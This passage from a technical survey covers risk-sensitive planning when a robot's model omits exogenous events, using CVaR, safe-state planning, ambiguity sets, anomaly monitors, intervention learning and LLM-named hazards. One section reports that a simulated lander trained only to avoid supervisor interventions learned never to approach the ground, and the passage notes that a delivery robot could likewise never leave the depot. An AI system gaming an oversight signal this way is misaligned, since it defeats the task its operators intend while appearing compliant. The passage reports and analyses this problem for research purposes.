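So far, the delivery robot's detour has always taken 15 minutes. Suppose the detour crosses a bridge that is closed on 3% of trips, and a closure makes the trip take 200 minutes. The detour's true CVaR at α = 0.1 is then (0.03 × 200 + 0.07 × 15) / 0.1 = 70.5 minutes, compared with 46 for the short route. The robot's choice of route depends on what its model includes about the bridge.

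| Closure in the model | Detour's CVaR in the model | Route the robot takes | True CVaR of that route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct probability, 0.03 | 70.5 | Short route | 46 |
| Wrong probability, 0.01 | 33.5 | Detour | 70.5 |
| Missing | 15 | Detour | 70.5 |

If the model omits the closure, the robot's caution makes it choose the detour, which is the worse route. A risk-neutral planner with the same model would take the short route, because its average of 13.6 minutes is below the model's 15 minutes for the detour. That would be the right choice, but only by luck, because the model does not include the closure that raises the detour's average to 20.6 minutes.

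### Events that the model contains

An agent cannot stop most exogenous events, but it can sometimes keep them from affecting its plan. Blythe (1994), in *Planning with External Events*, describes a planner whose model gives each event a list of preconditions and a fixed probability of happening in any hour when they hold. In the main example, a package has to travel from a post office in Pittsburgh to one in Seattle by taxi, plane and a second taxi. A package left unprotected at an airport gets lost with probability 0.1 per hour. A waiting taxi drives to the other end of its city with probability 0.2 per hour. The planner works in four steps:

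1. It makes a plan that ignores all events.
2. It finds events that could spoil the plan and calculates how likely each failure is.
3. It picks a failure and either adds a branch to follow after the event, removes one of the event's preconditions, or shortens the time during which the event can happen.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the plan's probability of success reaches a set threshold.

The plane lands after six hours. By then, the Seattle taxi has a 0.477 chance of being at the airport instead of the post office, in which case the first plan fails. If the taxi is still at the post office, the package has a 0.1 chance of getting lost while the taxi drives to the airport. The first plan therefore works only about 47% of the time. The planner makes that drive optional, which raises the success rate to about 95%, and then adds a step to store the package in an airport locker, where it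 cannot get lost.

A risk measure can only rank the plans that a search has found. A search that looks one action ahead would miss the locker, because opening it is useless until the agent also puts the package inside. Blythe's planner finds this pair of actions by working backwards from the event's preconditions. This works only because someone wrote into the model that protected packages do not get lost. The planner considers only the probability of success, so it treats all failures as equally bad.

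A planner can also remove an event from its model during planning. The planner in *Plan Development using Local Probabilistic Models* (2013) removes states whose probability is below a threshold, and it raises the threshold if it cannot schedule all the actions needed to prevent failures. In one example, it removes every state that follows "flight into a tornado", so the plan is no better prepared for a tornado than if the model had never included one.

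### Moving between safe states

*Planning and Acting with Non-Deterministic Events* (Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilát, 2020) models events that may or may not happen after each action, without assigning them probabilities. A state is safe if no sequence of these events can make the goal unreachable while the agent does nothing. A plan is robust if it works whichever events occur. To build a robust plan, the planner tracks every fact that an event might have made false and allows an action only if none of its preconditions is among those facts.

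Long robust plans rarely exist, because more events can happen as more steps pass. The agent therefore travels from one safe state to the next:

1. It looks for a robust plan for the whole task and, if there is one, carries it out.
2. Otherwise, it looks for an ordinary plan with at most one unsafe action in a row, then at most two, and so on up to a limit.
3. It carries out the longest opening part of this plan that is certain to work and to end in a safe state.
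4. It observes the world and returns to step 3. If no part of the plan qualifies, it looks for a robust way to the next safe state, and if there is none, it waits.

In one test, an underwater robot collects samples in an area where a ship may pass. The robot can cross the first stretch of the ship's path immediately, because it needs five steps to cross and the ship needs eight to arrive. The ship could be at the second stretch by the time the robot reaches it, so the robot stops in a safe place, sees where the ship is and passes behind it.

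Chrpa and colleagues compared four methods on six problems of this kind and six in which an agent crosses platforms that shrink and disappear. They ran each method 100 times on each problem.

| Successful runs out of 100 | Ship problems | Platform problems |
|---|---|---|
| Replan when the next action is impossible | 49–98 | 1–24 |
| Replan after every event | 47–93 | 0–15 |
| Head for safety when the next state looks dangerous | 80–100 | 83–100 |
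| Move between safe states | 100 | 100 |

Replanning failed so often on the platforms because an agent cannot repair its plan after it has fallen. The safe-state method needed 0.4 to 7 seconds of planning per run on average. A planner that tried to prepare for every combination of events solved only one of the 12 problems within half an hour.

The simulator drew its events from the same list that the planner used, so the perfect scores apply only to events in the model. Experts also had to describe the safe states in advance. If a task has no robust way forward, the agent may avoid damage but wait forever without finishing the task.

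This method needs no probabilities, but it can fail if its assumption about timing is wrong. The robot's first crossing is safe only if the ship moves at most one cell for each of the robot's actions. Chrpa and Karpas (2024) drop this assumption in *On Verifying and Generating Robust Plans for Planning Tasks with Exogenous Events* and allow any possible sequence of events between two actions. Crossing the ship's path on the surface is then never robust, though a robot that can dive may still pass underneath. They also prove that checking whether a plan is robust is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Any plan that passes their faster check is robust, but the check misses some robust plans.

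*Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) relies less on experts because its algorithms determine whether an agent in a given state has a way to avoid failure. Designers still have to list the failures and every possible outcome of each action.

### A wrong probability

If the designers set the probability of a closure at 0.01, the detour's CVaR comes to 33.5 minutes and the robot takes the detour. The detour's true CVaR is 70.5 minutes. Using CVaR protects against a wrong model when it comes to the detour's average time, but not its CVaR.

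Designers who suspect that their probabilities are up to three times too low can divide α by three. This raises the detour's value to 70.5, which is correct. It also raises the short route's value to 100, even though that route's probability was already correct, so the robot still takes the detour.

Updating the estimate from experience is a better remedy. Suppose the estimate of 0.01 came from one closure in 100 trips. Two closures in the next 50 trips would raise it to 0.02 and the detour's CVaR to 52 minutes, and the robot would switch to the short route. At the true rate, the chance of at least two closures in 50 trips is only 44%, so the robot could keep making the mistake for some time.

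### A missing event

Let A be an event that has probability zero in the model, and let 1_A equal 1 if A happens and 0 otherwise. Since the weights ξ in the dual form of CVaR are at most 1/α, the probability of A after reweighting is

E[ξ · 1_A] ≤ P(A) / α = 0

The cost of A therefore adds nothing to the CVaR at any α, however long the delay. Designers can account for the closure by lowering α only if the model gives it a positive probability p. When α is at or below p, the CVaR reflects the closure's full cost, and the detour's CVaR is 200 minutes.

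Variance, VaR, entropic risk and limits on the probability of failure depend only on the distribution of costs, so an event with probability zero in the agent's model does not affect them, whatever cost the designers attach to it. Simulated runs never include the event. Bayes' rule also keeps its probability at zero after any new observation, because it multiplies the old probability by the likelihood of that observation.

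Planners that prepare a response to every possibility face this limit too. *Planning for Contingencies* (Pryor and Collins, 1996) describes Cassandra, which builds a separate branch for each outcome of each known source of uncertainty. A typical plan is to take Western Avenue and use Ashland if Western is blocked. Cassandra ignores probabilities, so it cannot neglect an outcome for being unlikely. But Pryor and Collins acknowledge that it cannot handle exogenous events because it cannot predict them, and that its plans may fail if its designers overlook a source of uncertainty or one of its outcomes. Designers can partly get around this by treating an outside event as an unknown fact about the starting situation, such as whether a bridge is already closed, but only if they think of the event in advance.

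### Wider ambiguity sets

Whether a distributionally robust planner can allow for a missing event depends on how the designers measure the closeness of two models. A common measure is the relative entropy of an alternative model Q with respect to the agent's model P:

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) · ln( Q(y) / P(y) )

If Q gives any probability to a 200-minute trip and P gives it none, D is infinite, so an ambiguity set of this kind excludes the closure however large its radius. Swapping P and Q avoids this, but someone must then list 200 minutes as a possible travel time. The swapped set also lets the adversary add 200-minute trips to the short route. With a radius just large enough to include the closure, the detour has a value of 70.5 and the short route at least 101, so the robot still takes the detour.

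A Wasserstein set can cover outcomes to which the model gives no probability. Turning a certain 15-minute trip into one that takes 200 minutes 3% of the time is a distance of 0.03 × 185 = 5.55 minutes. With that radius, the worst-case CVaR at α = 0.1 is 55.5 minutes higher for every route:

| | Model's CVaR | With a radius of 5.55 minutes | True CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 46 | 101.5 | 46 |
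| Detour | 15 | 70.5 | 70.5 |

The detour's value is now exactly right, but the value of the short route is far too high, so the robot makes the same mistake as before. The set would still be useful if the robot had to decide whether to accept the errand, because the size of the worst case would then matter as well as the ranking of the routes.

To correct the choice between routes, the designers have to make the detour's radius at least 3.1 minutes larger than the short route's. They might do so if the robot has driven the short route thousands of times and the detour hardly ever. The routes have equal CVaRs when the closure probability is about 1.7%. The designers could be 95% confident that the probability is lower than this only after the robot had crossed the bridge 178 times without meeting a closure.

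Only real crossings give evidence about whether the bridge closes. The radius in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* shrinks with simulated visits, even though simulating a model without closures gives no such evidence. The paper says the planner stays safe under distributional shifts, but this cannot hold for a shift that the simulations never contain.

### What the agent gains when it can see the event

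An online planner can respond to a closure it did not predict. Suppose the robot reaches the bridge after six minutes, sees that it is closed, drives back and takes the short route. The trip then takes 22 minutes, or 112 if the short route is also blocked. This lowers the detour's true CVaR from 70.5 to 18.2 minutes. If the robot cannot turn back on the short route, that route's CVaR is still 46 minutes. The detour is then the better choice, although its value in the robot's model is still 15.

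The improvement requires that the robot's sensors detect the closure, that its model can represent a road as impassable, and that the robot can still turn back. If the road to the bridge is one-way, the robot detects the closure too late to turn back, and the trip takes 200 minutes. An agent that does not know what might go wrong therefore has a reason to prefer actions it can undo, although this may lengthen every trip on which nothing goes wrong.

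Pryor and Collins use a combination safe to explain the advantage of planning during execution. Cassandra must prepare a branch for every possible combination, while an agent that plans as it goes can find out the combination first and then plan the rest. They also point out that early actions may interfere with later ones the agent has not yet planned, and that gathering information can change the world and make the goal impossible to achieve.

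Fixed reaction rules have a similar advantage, in their view, because designers can write a rule for a situation without foreseeing what would cause it. The rule "stop if the road ahead is impassable" works for a flood, a parade or a closed bridge. But stopping is not always safe. Chrpa and colleagues' underwater robot waits only where none of the listed ships can go, and an unlisted boat could still hit it there.

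### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

Some events missing from the model have effects it cannot represent. In the office example, an attempt to move to the next room works 90% of the time. Suppose someone has locked the door, but the model doesn't include locks. After each failed attempt, the planner still predicts a 90% chance of success, so it tries again, possibly indefinitely.

A monitor can catch this by tracking how probable the observations are under the model. Three failures in a row have a probability of 0.001, so an alarm set at that threshold would go off after the third failure. If the door were unlocked, the alarm would go off by mistake in only one of every 1,000 sets of three attempts. The alarm shows that the model is probably wrong, but not what is wrong with it. It also cannot go off until the event has a visible effect, so it would not warn the delivery robot about the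 bridge before the robot sets out.

Other detectors learn from examples of failure. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), a person watches a robot's runs and flags unsafe behaviour. The method then identifies a region of states that is guaranteed to contain a chosen share of future errors. The guarantee requires future errors to resemble the flagged ones, and errors caused by a new kind of event may not. The uncertainty check that Iqbal and Kumar use for damaged robots is likewise not guaranteed to detect damage unlike that in its source population.

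Detection also has to come early enough for the agent to act. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, stresses that safety means intervening before harm occurs. *SafeLoop* (2026) saves safe states while a robot arm works and returns the arm to one of them when it predicts a hazard. Its predictor learns one group of hazards that covers collisions, uncontrolled movement and getting stuck, and another that covers objects the arm drops, topples or disturbs.

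These categories describe effects, so the predictor might recognise a stuck arm even if the cause is new. It has no category for other kinds of harm, such as a liquid damaging electronics. Returning to a saved state moves only the arm, so it cannot repair a glass that has already broken.

### Learning from people who step in

People often notice dangers that are missing from a robot's model. *InterScenes* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,190 traffic encounters recorded in Shanghai from a car with assisted driving switched on. The safety driver took over in about 70 of them. At the most dangerous moment of these takeover encounters, the median time to collision was 0.97 seconds, compared with 2.99 seconds in ordinary encounters. A planner that reacted only at that moment would often have had less than a second to respond.

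Some drivers took over while the distances were still large. One of them explained in an interview that they had based the decision on how the situation was likely to develop. Such a takeover provides information that distance and speed measurements do not include. Tian and colleagues do not say how many takeovers were of this kind, so it is unclear how much a planner could learn from them.

*MILE* (2025) treats an operator's decision to intervene as a prediction that the robot may fail, so the robot can learn both from interventions and from the moments when the operator leaves it alone. This inference depends on what the operator knows. An operator who doesn't know that a bridge is closed will let the robot drive to it, and the robot will learn that the detour is safe.

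An intervention also shows that the robot should stop what it is doing, but not what it should do instead. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) demonstrates this problem with a simulated lander that a supervisor stops whenever it descends too fast near the ground. When an earlier method trained the lander only to avoid interventions, the lander learned to stay away from the ground altogether. A delivery robot could similarly avoid all interventions by never leaving the depot.

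Their own method, RIFT, starts from an existing policy π₀ that already does part of the task, and looks for the policy π with the lowest value of

E Σₜ γᵗ · [ φ(sₜ, aₜ) + ω · D( π(sₜ) ‖ π₀(sₜ) ) ]

Here φ is the probability that the supervisor intervenes, D is the relative entropy between the two policies' action choices, and ω sets how closely the new policy stays to the old one. The lander then learned to land. Pronovost and colleagues prove that an exact solution never has a higher intervention rate than the original policy. RIFT also improved more consistently than the earlier method when interventions carried little information.

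The relative entropy has the same effect on actions as on events. If the original policy never turns back at a bridge, D is infinite for any policy that does, so RIFT cannot learn to turn back. The theory avoids this by assuming that the original policy gives every action some probability.

### Hazards named by a language model

A language model can suggest events that the designers forgot. *Context-Aware LLM-Based Safe Control Against Latent Risks* (Luu, Ho and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 to look for dangers that a car's cameras cannot see. If the cameras show a school bus, GPT-4 lists children as a possible hidden hazard and recommends slowing down and keeping a distance. It then writes these recommendations as constraints for a controller that plans the car's speed.

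The system was tested in three simulated scenes: one with a school bus, one with teenagers on the pavement and one with adults on the pavement. It kept a greater distance from people than a controller that reacted only to visible dangers. Unlike a controller that always assumed the worst, it did not slow down for the adults.

This is weak evidence that a language model can find events missing from the agent's model. Children hidden behind a school bus are a well-known hazard, and Luu and colleagues did not measure how many less familiar dangers the language model would miss or how many false ones it would add. In the simulation, someone stepped into the road half the time, far more often than in real traffic, which makes slowing down look more worthwhile than it usually is.

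In *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025) use a vision-language model to estimate how risky it is to bring one object near another, then adjust that estimate using videos of people handling objects safely. They report that the results match human preferences. The output is a relative measure of risk, so a planner can use it to decide which of two paths looks safer but not to check whether the chance of failure is below 1%.

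A planner that uses CVaR needs a probability for each hazard on its list. Suppose a language model adds the possibility that the bridge is closed. If the designers give this a probability of 1%, the robot still takes the detour. If they give it 2%, the detour's CVaR rises to 52 minutes and the robot correctly takes the short route. But if the list also includes an imaginary 2% chance of a fallen tree that makes the short route take 200 minutes, that route's CVaR rises to 84 minutes and the robot chooses the detour again.
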